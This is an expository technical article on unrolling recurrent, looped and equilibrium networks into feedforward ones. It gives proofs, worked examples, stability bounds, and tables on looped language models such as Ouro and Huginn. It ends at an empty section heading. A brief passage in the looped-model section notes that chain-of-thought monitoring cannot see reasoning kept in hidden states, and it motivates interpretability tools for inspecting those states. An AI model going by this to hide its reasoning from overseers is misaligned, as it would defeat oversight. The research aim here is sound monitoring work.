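# Unrolling recurrent and weight-shared neural networks into feedforward networks, and which analysis tools carry over

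## Recurrent, weight-shared and feedforward networks

A feedforward neural network computes its output in a single pass. Each layer transforms what earlier layers produced, and no unit's output returns to that unit. A recurrent neural network has connections that form loops, so a unit's output at one step helps determine its own output at the next. For any fixed number of steps, one can rewrite a recurrent network as a feedforward one by using a separate copy of its layers for each step. Researchers have used this conversion since the 1980s to train recurrent networks. It matters again because some recent language models run the same block of layers several times for each token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) they produce, while most methods for inspecting language models were developed on models that run each layer once per token.

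Running those methods on a converted looped model is mostly a software problem. However, it takes a proof or an experiment to know that a method's output means the same thing there as it does on an ordinary feedforward network.

### Definitions

A network's computation can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity that depends on it. The network is feedforward if this graph is acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, give the same condition in terms of layers. The units can be arranged so that none influences a unit in its own layer or a lower one, though connections may skip layers.

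A recurrent network applies one function again and again to its own result:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t; W)$$

Here $h_t$ is the state after step $t$, $x_t$ is the input that arrives at that step, and $W$ stands for the weights. The function $f$ is the shared block, and a step is one application of it. Neither $f$ nor $W$ changes with $t$. Unrolling (many authors write "unfolding") means writing out each application of the block as its own layer. For three steps this gives

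$$h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1; W), x_2; W), x_3; W)$$

which contains three applications of $f$ and no cycle. The notation assumes that time comes in discrete steps and that all units update together, as Rumelhart and his co-authors also assumed.

The weights $W$ appear three times in that expression. Using the same parameters at more than one place in a computation is called weight sharing, or weight tying. A network that processes a sentence word by word, applying the block once per word, shares weights over time and is recurrent in time. A network that applies the block several times to the same input shares weights over depth and is recurrent in depth. A convolutional layer shares weights within the layer by applying one small filter at every position in an image. Engineers treat convolutional networks as feedforward. Convolution creates no cycle to unroll, so the question of what unrolling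 preserves arises only for sharing over time and over depth.

Recurrence in depth is a special case of the formula above. The block either receives only the previous state, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}; W)$, with the encoded input as the starting state $h_0$, or also receives the encoded input $e$ at every step, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, e; W)$, which is called input injection. A state $h^*$ is a fixed point if $f(h^*, e; W) = h^*$, and once the block reaches it, further steps leave the state unchanged.

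Unrolling can produce two different networks. In the tied unrolled network, the copies of the block must keep equal weights. In the untied unrolled network, each copy has its own weights, which start out equal but may diverge once they are trained or edited. The two networks compute the same function at conversion. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020), a review of recurrence in vision, describes the larger class that results from removing the tying constraint as a deep feedforward "super-model", possibly with extra connections, that contains the unrolled recurrent network as a special case.

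Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte also argue that feedforward architectures are a subclass of recurrent ones, because a feedforward network is a recurrent network whose cyclic connections are absent or have weight zero. The usual view reverses this inclusion, on the grounds that every finite-time recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent. Both inclusions hold, the first for wiring diagrams and the second for the functions that networks compute in a given number of steps. The two classes are also closely related in practice. The same review cites work by Liao and Poggio on residual networks, deep feedforward vision models in which each block adds its result to its input. With certain weights constrained to be equal, such a network is formally recurrent, and the constrained networks performed about as well as the unconstrained ones on vision benchmarks.

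### The origin of the equivalence

The usual reference for the equivalence is *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book on the powers and limits of simple neural networks. The best-known wording is a 1986 paraphrase by Rumelhart and colleagues, who credited Minsky and Papert, without giving a page number, with the point that any recurrent network has a feedforward counterpart "with identical behavior (over a finite period of time)". The time limit is necessary because a network that may run forever has no finite unrolled form.

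In 1969 the remark had little practical use, because nobody had a good general method for training networks of many layers, and Minsky and Papert's intuition was that extending the perceptron to many layers would prove sterile. Backpropagation provided such a method by passing error signals backwards, layer by layer, to compute how the output error depends on each weight. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented it as an answer to Minsky and Papert's pessimism in their 1986 chapter, which they had circulated as a technical report in September 1985. Through the conversion, backpropagation could also train recurrent networks.

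The chapter's illustration is a network of two units, each connected to itself and to the other. The feedforward version has a separate pair of units for each time step, with the same weights between every layer and the next. To train it, one runs the network forward for some number of steps, passes the error back through the same number, and computes for each copy of each weight the change that backpropagation prescribes. If every copy received its own change, the copies would drift apart and the result would no longer correspond to any recurrent network. So one adds the changes up and applies the total to all copies:

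$$\Delta W = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta W_t$$

Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that the main problem with the procedure is memory, because each unit has to store its activation at every step of the forward pass.

In their first test, they set an arbitrary pattern of bits on a ring of three or five units, let the network run for two steps, and scored only the final state, which had to be the original pattern shifted two places to the left. The natural solution is to shift the pattern one place per step. The network always found this solution, in fewer than 200 passes through the possible patterns, when all biases were held negative so that units stayed off unless something turned them on. Without that constraint, other solutions appeared. In some of them, the units passed through the complement of the shifted pattern, with every bit reversed, or through something more complicated. These networks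 matched a shift register only after even numbers of steps, which was possible because training didn't score the state after step one. An unrolled network reproduces the intermediate states of its own recurrent original as well as the final output, but identical outputs from two separately trained networks are no evidence that their intermediate states match.

A second experiment used 25 sequences of six items, in which the first two items determined the other four. A network with 30 hidden units learned 20 of the sequences and then completed four of the five it had not seen. A second run that started from different random weights completed all five. The researchers measured errors at every step that required an output, not only at the last one.

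The procedure is called backpropagation through time, and several researchers developed it independently. Werbos, in *Backpropagation Through Time*, describes the underlying method as a way to calculate derivatives exactly in any large system composed of known, differentiable functions. An unrolled recurrent network is such a system. Weight sharing matters only at the end, when the gradient contributions from the copies are summed. For long sequences, practitioners often use a truncated form that passes errors back through only a fixed number of recent steps, which saves memory but makes the gradient inexact.

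### Looped language models

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer combines an attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, with a small network that processes each token separately. A standard transformer runs through its stack once per forward pass, while a looped transformer applies one block of layers several times. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) reports that several research groups have released looped language models of roughly 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. Looping lets a model do more computation per token without storing more weights. Developers also hope that the model will do in its hidden states some of the intermediate reasoning that other models write out as text.

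Olszowiec and colleagues note that monitoring a model's written chain of thought cannot reveal reasoning the model never writes down. The alternative is to examine the model's internal states, and the obvious tools for that were built for standard transformers. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, start from an observation by Gurnee and colleagues that a feedforward network with one layer per step can imitate a recurrent network, which is the case where the layers share weights. Gurnee and colleagues added that they did not know whether depth in a transformer plays a similar role to recurrence in a brain.

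Looped models differ in how much of the network they loop. Ouro loops its entire stack. The others run some layers once before the loop (the prelude) and some once after it (the coda). To compare looped models with ordinary ones, researchers count virtual layers, where each execution of a physical layer counts as one. With $p$ layers in the prelude, $k$ in the looped block, $c$ in the coda and $T$ steps, the virtual depth is $p + kT + c$.

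The models also differ in what the block receives. Ouro uses the embedded prompt as the starting state, and later steps have access to the prompt only through the state. Huginn-0125, Parcae and the retrofitted recurrent models start from random noise and inject the encoded prompt at every step. The retrofitted models are existing feedforward models, such as Llama or OLMo-2, in which developers turned part of the stack into a loop. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that inject the prompt project it and the state together into the ordinary width of the network before the block runs. Huginn, for instance, concatenates the two and applies a learned matrix. LoopUS is also converted from a feedforward model, Qwen3-1.7B, but it passes on only the state.

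Ouro and Huginn also differ in training. Ouro always runs four steps in training, and its developers trained the output head on the state after each one. This is deep supervision, which descends from the per-step targets of 1986. Huginn's developers drew the number of steps at random, trained only the final output, and used truncated backpropagation through an average of eight steps.

| Model | Physical layers (prelude + block + coda) | Steps in training | Virtual layers | Input injection | Deep supervision |
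|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 24, all looped | 4 | 96 | no | yes |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48, all looped | 4 | 192 | no | yes |
| Huginn-0125 (3.5B) | 2 + 4 + 2 | random, mean 32 | 68 at 16 steps, 132 at 32 | yes | no |
| Parcae-1.3B | 8 + 8 + 8 | random, mean 8 | 80 at 8 steps | yes | – |
| Rec-OLMo (retrofitted OLMo-2) | 4 + 6 + 4 | random, mean 16 | 104 at 16 steps | yes | – |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 2 + 25 + 1 | up to 20, with a learned stopping rule | up to 503 | no | – |

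The layer and step counts come from Olszowiec and colleagues, and the virtual depths follow from the formula. The last column is based on Wang and Reid, who compare only two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, so some entries are dashes. Even the smallest of these models is deep once unrolled. For comparison, Wang and Reid's feedforward baseline has 64 layers and ten times the parameters of Ouro-2.6B.

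### The tools at issue

Formal verification proves that a network's outputs satisfy a property for every input in a given set, for example that no change smaller than a certain size can alter an image's label. A verifier may compute bounds on the possible values layer by layer, or encode the whole network as a system of constraints for a solver. For recurrent networks, an alternative to unrolling is to find an invariant, which is a property of the state that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds after any number of steps.

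Gradient attribution estimates how much a given output depended on each part of the input or each internal unit. It computes each score from the derivative of the output with respect to that part or unit. Because the derivative at a single point can mislead, some variants average it along a path from a neutral baseline input to the actual one.

A lens maps an intermediate state to the vocabulary, so that one can read which tokens the state favours. The logit lens applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix to a state from the middle of the network, whereas the tuned lens first passes the state through a map trained for the purpose. The Jacobian lens, which Wang and Reid extend to looped models, derives its map from the model itself, as the average derivative of a later state with respect to an earlier one,

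$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{target}}}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

where $v$ is the layer that one wants to read and the average runs over a body of text. Multiplying the state by $J_v$ carries it forward to the target layer, and the output matrix then converts it into tokens.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some label from the network's states. For instance, Blayney and colleagues train one at every virtual layer to predict the answer to multiple-choice questions. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the state, but not that the network uses it.

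A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that individual directions correspond to concepts a person can name. The dictionary depends on the states it was trained on, which usually come from one layer.

Activation patching tests whether an internal activation causally affects a network's output. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces one activation in the first run with the corresponding activation from the second, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the activation carries information that differs between the inputs and affects the output.

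Circuit discovery applies such tests on a large scale. It searches for a small subgraph of attention heads, other components and the connections between them that accounts for the network's behaviour on one task. The result is a claim about which parts of the graph produce that behaviour, so it depends on what researchers count as a part.

Weight editing changes a model's parameters, typically with a small correction to one matrix in one layer, so that the model answers a particular question differently and otherwise behaves as before. In an unrolled network, such an edit can be confined to one copy of the block only if the weights are untied, because tied weights are shared by every step.

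## The equivalence, its proof and its conditions

The tools described above work on graphs without cycles. Unrolling turns a recurrent network into such a graph, and there is a short proof that the new graph computes the same function. The conditions for this equivalence need more explanation, because several networks in use meet them only with an extra technique, and some meet them only approximately.

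### The construction and the proof

Suppose a recurrent network has a shared block $f$ with weights $W$, a starting state $h_0$ and a readout $g$ that turns the last state into the output. Unrolling it for $T$ steps produces $T$ copies of the block, and copy $t$ has its own weights $W_t$, all equal to $W$. The first copy receives $h_0$, and each later copy receives the state from the copy before it. Copy $t$ also receives the input $x_t$, and $g$ takes the state from the last copy. Every connection between copies runs from a lower number to a higher one, so if the block has no cycle inside it, the whole graph has none.

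Write $\tilde h_t$ for the state that leaves copy $t$. The claim is that $\tilde h_t = h_t$ for every $t$ from 0 to $T$, and the proof is by induction. At $t = 0$ both states are $h_0$. If the two states agree at $t-1$, then

$$\tilde h_t = f(\tilde h_{t-1}, x_t; W_t) = f(h_{t-1}, x_t; W) = h_t$$

The first equality follows from the wiring of copy $t$, the second from the agreement at $t-1$ and the equal weights, and the third from the definition of the recurrent network. Since $\tilde h_T = h_T$, the outputs $g(\tilde h_T)$ and $g(h_T)$ are equal too.

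The proof doesn't depend on the internal structure of $f$, so the block can be one layer of neurons or 48 transformer layers. It also shows that every quantity inside copy $t$, not just the output, equals the corresponding quantity at step $t$ of the recurrent network. On a computer, the two versions agree to the last bit if they run the same floating-point operations in the same order. Software that merges or reorders operations can introduce small rounding differences.

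The proof assumes a formula for $h_t$, which a wiring diagram with several areas and feedback connections doesn't determine. If areas A and B drive each other, B can respond at each step to A's old value or to its new one. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out this freedom, and in their illustration they run one full forward pass and then update the areas in ascending order. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, call the unrolling of a cyclic graph "not well defined" and resolve this by assuming that every connection takes one unit of time. Different update schedules generally give different functions, and each unrolled network is equivalent to the recurrent network run on the same schedule. In a looped transformer, the order of the layers fixes the schedule.

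### A worked example

Let the state be a single number, with

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. For the inputs $x = (1, -0.2, 0.4)$, the recurrent network computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0 + 1) = 1$$
$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - 0.2) = 0.3$$
$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.15 + 0.4) = 0.55$$

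The unrolled network is a function of three inputs with one unit in each of three layers:

$$F(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + x_2) + x_3)$$

Substituting the inputs from the inside outwards gives 1, then 0.3, then 0.55.

In this form, $x_2$ and $x_3$ enter above the first layer. Some software requires each layer to take input only from the layer directly below, so the early layers have to carry the later inputs upwards. A single ReLU unit can't carry $-0.2$, but a pair can, because $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

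If the weight in the example changes from 0.5 to 0.6 in the second copy only, the copies no longer share a weight, and the states become 1, 0.4 and 0.6. No recurrent network of the original form produces these states, because the second state requires a shared weight of 0.6, which would make the third 0.64.

### Steps, input length and starting state

The number of steps must be finite and known before the feedforward network is built, because the network has one copy of the block for each step. Ouro runs for four steps. Huginn can run for 16 or 32, and each choice gives a different feedforward network. The two networks are identical through the sixteenth copy of the block, after which the 16-step network continues to the coda and the 32-step network to a seventeenth copy.

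For a network recurrent in time, the number of steps is the length of the input, so that length must be fixed or bounded. If it is bounded, one builds the network for the longest sequence and pads shorter ones, but the padding must not change the output. In the scalar example, the two-item sequence $(1, -0.2)$ ends in state 0.3. Adding a zero at the end changes the final state to 0.15, while adding it at the front keeps the final state at 0.3, because the block maps state 0 and input 0 to state 0. In general, one either finds padding that doesn't affect the output or reads the output at the sequence's true last step.

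Both versions must also start from the same state $h_0$. Huginn and the retrofitted models start from random noise, so two runs of the same recurrent network on the same prompt can differ. Fixing the random seed removes this problem. Alternatively, $h_0$ can be treated as another input to the unrolled network, and the proof then holds for each draw of the noise. Both solutions also work for any other random numbers the block uses.

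The block doesn't have to be identical at every step, because the induction also works for a known sequence of blocks $f_1, \dots, f_T$. Liao and Poggio needed different blocks for batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their mean and spread over many training examples. Sharing those statistics across steps generally hurt performance, and computing them separately for each step restored it. The resulting network still unrolls exactly, but its copies are no longer fully tied, and it can't run past the last step that has statistics.

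### Stopping that depends on the input

In some recurrent networks, the number of steps depends on the input. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe an image classifier by Spoerer and colleagues that stops when its confidence, measured by the entropy of its class probabilities, is high enough. It takes few steps on many images and more on hard ones. LoopUS has a learned stopping rule with a limit of 20 steps.

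As long as there is a maximum, the construction survives. Let $q(h) = 1$ if the rule says to stop at state $h$, and $q(h) = 0$ otherwise. Unroll to the maximum $T_{\max}$ and add a mask $m_t$ that equals 1 while the network is still running, starting from $m_0 = 1$:

$$\tilde h_t = m_{t-1}\, f(\tilde h_{t-1}, x_t; W) + (1 - m_{t-1})\,\tilde h_{t-1}$$
$$m_t = m_{t-1}\,(1 - q(\tilde h_t))$$

Suppose the original stops at step $\tau$. Until then the mask is 1 and the earlier induction applies, so $\tilde h_\tau = h_\tau$. Then $q$ sets the mask to 0, where it stays, so every later copy passes the state on unchanged. The last copy therefore outputs $h_\tau$, which is what the original returns. If the rule never fires, both versions end at $T_{\max}$.

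The mask brings in operations that the original block may not contain. One is the multiplication of a state by 0 or 1. A ReLU layer can do this when the values lie between 0 and 1, with a gate that appears in *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes from a university course on the theory of neural networks:

$$\mathrm{if}(b, v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v + b - 1)$$

This equals $v$ when $b = 1$ and 0 when $b = 0$. The other new operation is the stopping test, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. A ReLU network computes only continuous functions, so an exact test needs a separate threshold unit, which a tool that handles only ReLU layers can't process. The masked network also runs every copy on every input and discards the unused results, so it loses the time saved by early stopping.

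### Inputs of unbounded length

Without a bound on length, no single unrolled network will do. Parity is the standard illustration. The task is to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A recurrent network needs to remember only whether the count so far is odd, and at each bit it replaces the state $h$ by the exclusive-or of $h$ and $x$, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A single layer can't compute exclusive-or. The lecture notes get around this by moving the linear half of a two-layer block into the next step. For parity, two ReLU units are enough:

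$$a_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_{t-1} - 2b_{t-1} + x_t)$$
$$b_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_{t-1} - 2b_{t-1} + x_t - 1)$$

Both $a_t$ and $b_t$ start at 0, and the answer is $a_t - 2b_t$. On the string 110, the pair $(a, b)$ goes through $(1, 0)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, so the answer is 1, then 0, then 0. The string has two ones, so the final 0 is correct.

These two units can process a string of any length. Unrolling them for three steps gives a network with three inputs, which cannot take a fourth bit. Covering all lengths requires a family of feedforward networks, one for each length or each bound on length. The family has a short description because the same two equations generate all its members. But a tool applied to one member gives a result about one length, and extending that result to other lengths requires a further argument.

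The number of steps is predictable for parity, but not for every recurrent network that may keep computing after its input ends. A theorem by Siegelmann and Sontag, which the lecture notes prove, shows that such a network, with rational weights and numbers of unlimited precision, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The construction stores the machine's tape in two stacks and each stack in a few fractions. To push a symbol, the network divides the stored fractions by three and adds 2/3 to the one that belongs to that symbol. Reading and removing the top symbol take similarly simple arithmetic. After the input ends, the network emits a null symbol at each step until the simulated machine halts, which may never happen.

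There are only finitely many strings of a given length, so some finite number of steps covers all those on which the machine halts. An unrolled network of sufficient depth therefore exists for each input length, but no general procedure can compute such a depth, because it would solve the halting problem. Given a bound $T(n)$ on the number of steps for inputs of length $n$, a sufficient depth can be computed, but the simulated machine is also limited to $T(n)$ steps. With a polynomial bound, these networks recognise exactly the problems that a Turing machine can decide in polynomial time.

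The theorem depends on unlimited precision, because a longer tape needs fractions with more digits. A physical computer stores the state in a fixed number of bits, so a network running on it has finitely many possible states and is a finite automaton, though usually an enormous one. The lecture notes prove a special case, in which a network with integer weights, activations clipped between 0 and 1, and $d$ state units corresponds to an automaton with $2^d + 1$ states. Finite precision limits what the network can compute, but not the length of its input. For example, parity needs only two states, but no single unrolled network can compute it for inputs of every length.

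### Models defined by a fixed point

In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) define the model's output through a fixed point $h^*$ of the block. They find $h^*$ with a root-finding algorithm instead of running the block a set number of times, so the model has no last step. They describe the result as equivalent to a weight-tied feedforward network of infinite depth. Unrolling the block for $T$ steps generally gives a last state that is only near $h^*$.

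One can say how near if the block is a contraction in its state. This means that there is a number $c < 1$ such that, for any two states $h$ and $h'$ and the same input,

$$\|f(h, e; W) - f(h', e; W)\| \le c\,\|h - h'\|$$

A contraction has exactly one fixed point. Because the block leaves $h^*$ unchanged,

$$\|h_T - h^*\| = \|f(h_{T-1}, e; W) - f(h^*, e; W)\| \le c\,\|h_{T-1} - h^*\|$$

Applying the same step $T$ times gives

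$$\|h_T - h^*\| \le c^T\,\|h_0 - h^*\|$$

The right-hand side contains the unknown $h^*$, but one more line removes it. By the triangle inequality, $\|h_0 - h^*\| \le \|h_0 - h_1\| + c\,\|h_0 - h^*\|$, so

$$\|h_T - h^*\| \le \frac{c^T}{1 - c}\,\|h_1 - h_0\|$$

and everything on the right is available after a single step. If the readout can magnify differences by at most a factor $L_g$, the error in the output is at most $L_g$ times this.

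In the scalar example with a constant input of 1, the fixed point is 2 and $c = 0.5$. Starting from 0, the state goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and after ten steps it is about 1.998. It never reaches 2 in exact arithmetic. The number of copies needed depends heavily on $c$. The bound guarantees that the initial error has shrunk a thousandfold after 10 steps if $c = 0.5$, after 66 if $c = 0.9$, and after 688 if $c = 0.99$. If the block has several layers, each step adds all of them to the depth. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) gives the depth as $K \times L$ for $K$ iterations of an $L$-layer map, and notes that the number of iterations depends on the difficulty of the input as well as on the contraction rate.

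Many equilibrium models have no proof of contraction. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) notes that in general neither the existence nor the uniqueness of the fixed point is guaranteed. It lists variants built to provide a guarantee, such as monotone operator equilibrium networks, which always have a fixed point, and positive concave ones, which have a unique fixed point. Bai and colleagues relied instead on observing that activations tended to settle when they ran trained weight-tied networks for many steps. With transformers, though, applying the block repeatedly usually produced oscillations around the fixed point, which Newton-type solvers found much more easily. For such a model, adding copies of the block to the unrolled network may not bring its output any closer to the state the solver returns.

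One can also unroll the solver. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which refines an estimate until it meets a set tolerance or reaches a maximum number of iterations. With that maximum and a mask, the computation is finite, and its unrolled form reproduces the deployed model exactly. Each layer is one solver update, which combines the block's result with a running estimate of an inverse matrix. The intermediate states are steps in the solver's search, so a different solver would reach the same $h^*$ through different states.

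An unrolled network returns an output in a fixed time, even when the recurrent original would not have settled. *Feed-forward approximations to dynamic recurrent network architectures* (2017) counts this as an advantage but notes that the output is inaccurate where the recurrent dynamics oscillate or are unstable. A simple check is the size of the last change of state, $\|h_T - h_{T-1}\|$. If the update is a contraction with constant $c$, the remaining error is at most $c/(1-c)$ times this size. If $c$ is unknown, a small last change suggests that the error is small but does not guarantee it.

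### Truncating stable recurrent networks

If a network recurrent in time is contractive, a feedforward network of fixed depth can also approximate it, within a tolerance, on inputs of unbounded length. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a recurrent network stable if applying its block with the same input multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some fixed $\lambda < 1$. They compare it with a truncated model that starts from a zero state and reads only the last $k$ inputs. They call any model with such a finite window "feed-forward" and admit that this may stretch the term, but their truncated model can be implemented as an ordinary feedforward network of depth $k$ with shared weights.

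Their bound needs a few more assumptions. Inputs have norm at most $B_x$, a change in the input changes the new state by at most $L_x$ times as much, the full network starts from $h_0 = 0$, and the block maps a zero state and a zero input to zero. Then $\|h_t\| \le \lambda\,\|h_{t-1}\| + L_x B_x$ at every step, and summing the geometric series shows that the state never exceeds $L_x B_x/(1-\lambda)$. When the truncated model starts from zero, its state therefore differs from the true one by at most this much. Each of the next $k$ steps shrinks the difference by a factor $\lambda$:

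$$\|h_t - h_t^{(k)}\| \le \frac{\lambda^k L_x B_x}{1 - \lambda}$$

Here $h_t^{(k)}$ is the truncated model's state. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ it is enough that

$$k \ge \log_{1/\lambda}\!\left(\frac{L_x B_x}{(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

The length of the sequence doesn't appear in this formula, so one feedforward network of depth $k$, sliding along the input, approximates the recurrent network on sequences of any length. In the scalar example, with inputs of size at most 1, a window of 11 steps keeps the error to at most 0.001. A window of two steps gives a final state of 0.4 instead of 0.55, an error of 0.15, which is within the guaranteed maximum of 0.5.

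Stability limits a network's memory. The influence of an input on a stable network's state decays at a geometric rate, so the network cannot compute parity on long strings with a fixed margin between its two answers. In the two-unit network above, changing the first bit changes the answer however long the string is, and the states produced by the two strings never come closer together.

The truncation result matters in practice only if useful networks are stable. A simple recurrent network with the tanh activation is stable if its recurrent weight matrix has norm below 1. For long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which use gates to control what the state keeps, Miller and Hardt found only rather restrictive sufficient conditions. They trained both kinds of network without constraints, and every resulting network was unstable. They then retrained them with the stability conditions enforced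 after each update.

| Task and measure | Simple, unstable | Simple, stable | LSTM, unstable | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyphonic music (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Slot-filling in travel queries (F1, higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Word-level language modelling (perplexity, lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
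| Character-level language modelling (bits per character, lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The simple networks performed almost as well when made stable, but they were poor language models to begin with. The LSTMs performed considerably worse on both language tasks when made stable. Miller (2018), in *When recurrent models don't need to be recurrent*, a blog post about the work, gave word-level perplexities of 92.3 and 95.1 for the LSTM and described the performance as the same. The table uses the less favourable figures from the March 2019 version of the paper.

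Miller and Hardt argue that the gap overstates how much stability hurts performance, because the unconstrained LSTMs behave stably on real data. They used gradient ascent to search for the pairs of states that the network pulls together least, using only input sequences from the dataset. The character-level model was contractive over about 80 steps, and the word-level model over about 100. Such a search can miss the worst pair, so the result supports the claim but doesn't prove it. Truncating the unstable networks gave more direct evidence, because longer windows soon stopped improving performance. This evidence concerns average performance on two benchmarks, whereas the bound covers every allowed input.

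They also proved a version for training. If the full and truncated models start from the same weights and are both trained by gradient descent with a learning rate that falls as $1/t$, a window that grows only logarithmically in the number of updates is enough for them to end up with nearly the same weights and predictions. The learning-rate condition seems to matter, since in their simulations the bound failed for constant rates and for rates falling as $1/\sqrt{t}$.

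### From feedforward to recurrent

A feedforward network can also be converted into a recurrent one, most simply by counting its absent feedback connections as connections of weight zero, as already mentioned. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte illustrate this with a set diagram in which the feedforward networks form a region inside the recurrent networks that finish in finite time. Arcs link each finite-time recurrent network to its unrolled version in the inner region. A dotted line separates networks that a given brain or device could accommodate from those it could not. Some arcs cross this line, because a recurrent network small enough to build can have an unrolled version that is too large. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte consider these cases especially interesting and say that no feedforward architecture can replace these recurrent networks. The claim is about resources, since the oversized unrolled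 version still computes the same function.

Setting feedback weights to zero gives a recurrent network that never uses its recurrence. Bai and colleagues prove something stronger, namely that any feedforward network of $L$ layers is equivalent to one block with fixed weights, applied $L$ times with input injection. The trick is to give each layer its own compartment of the state and let the block shift results from one compartment to the next. For three layers with weight matrices $W^{[0]}$, $W^{[1]}$ and $W^{[2]}$, the block multiplies the state and the input by

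$$W_z = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ W^{[1]} & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & W^{[2]} & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_x = \begin{bmatrix} W^{[0]} \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

adds the results and the biases, and applies each layer's own activation function to its compartment. After one step the first compartment holds the first layer's activations. After two steps the second compartment is correct as well, and after three all of them are. The depth stays the same, and the width of the state is the sum of the layers' widths.

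A fourth step would change nothing, so this block reaches its fixed point exactly in three steps from any starting state. Equilibrium models of this special kind therefore have an exact finite unrolling. The construction saves no weights, because the block contains every matrix of the original network. This is consistent with van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's remark that a feedforward network can be compressed into a smaller recurrent one only if it applies the same function repeatedly. Unrolling the block into three copies does not recover the original network, because every layer of the result is as wide as all the original layers together, and many of the units compute values that nothing uses.

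The shift construction gives the recurrent network access to the whole input at every step. Sperduti's *Equivalence Results between Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequences* treats a harder case. The feedforward network receives an entire sequence at once, padded with zeros to a maximum length, while the recurrent network receives one item at a time and has to store the earlier ones. His recurrent network keeps the feedforward network's hidden units and adds a linear memory, which he makes as small as he can by finding the directions that the stored histories occupy. The equivalence therefore holds over a given set of sequences and need not extend to others.

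Sperduti tried this on 71 sequences of up to 159 amino acids, predicting whether each position belongs to a helix. A feedforward network with 10 hidden units made 73 errors in 7,207 predictions. The recurrent network needed a state of 1,655 numbers to reproduce the feedforward network's outputs exactly, and 1,108 to reproduce all its yes-or-no predictions. Almost all of that state is memory, which the feedforward network didn't need because its input layer had 1,908 units.

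Liao and Poggio's case needs no such machinery. The update of a residual network is

$$h_t = K(h_{t-1}) + h_{t-1}$$

where $K$ is the nonlinear part of the block. If $K$ has the same weights in every layer, this is already a recurrent network whose input arrives only at the start, and the deep residual network is its unrolled form. An ordinary residual network follows the same equation with weights that change from step to step. Liao and Poggio conjectured that very deep networks succeed because they imitate recurrent computation. The comparable benchmark results of their tied and untied networks make this plausible. But similar accuracy is much weaker than the equality of functions proved above, since two networks can score the same and compute quite different things.

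### Generating text token by token

A language model generating text also runs in a loop, in which it reads the tokens so far, computes probabilities for the next one, picks a token and appends it. Over a whole generation, the growing text serves as the state, and the forward pass together with the choice of a token serves as the shared block. Miller remarks that a transformer is not really a recurrent model because it doesn't maintain a hidden state, but that is true only of a single forward pass. If the number of tokens is limited, the construction applies as before. The text has to fit a fixed maximum length, and a mask handles the end token.

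A looped language model therefore has an inner loop over depth within each forward pass and an outer loop over tokens. The virtual-layer counts for Ouro and the other models come from unrolling only the inner loop. If Ouro-1.4B, with its 96 virtual layers, generates 100 tokens, unrolling both loops gives a path of 9,600 layers.

If the model always picks the most probable token, the unrolled generation is an ordinary function of the prompt. Sampling makes the choice random, but we can treat the randomness as an input, as with a random starting state. Sampling at step $t$ can be done by laying the tokens' probabilities $p_t$ end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, drawing a uniform random number $u_t$ from that interval, and picking the token whose stretch contains $u_t$. With $u_1, \dots, u_T$ as additional inputs, generation is deterministic and the induction proof still holds. If the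 two versions draw their random numbers separately, their outputs have the same distribution, but individual outputs can differ.

Picking a token is a discontinuous step, with or without sampling. A tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the token unchanged but occasionally switches it, and then all the later text can differ. This does not affect exact equivalence, but it may break approximate equivalence. A truncated or unsettled model whose probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the original's can still pick a different token, and contraction within the forward pass does not limit how far the two texts then diverge.

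## What unrolling costs in size, memory and compute

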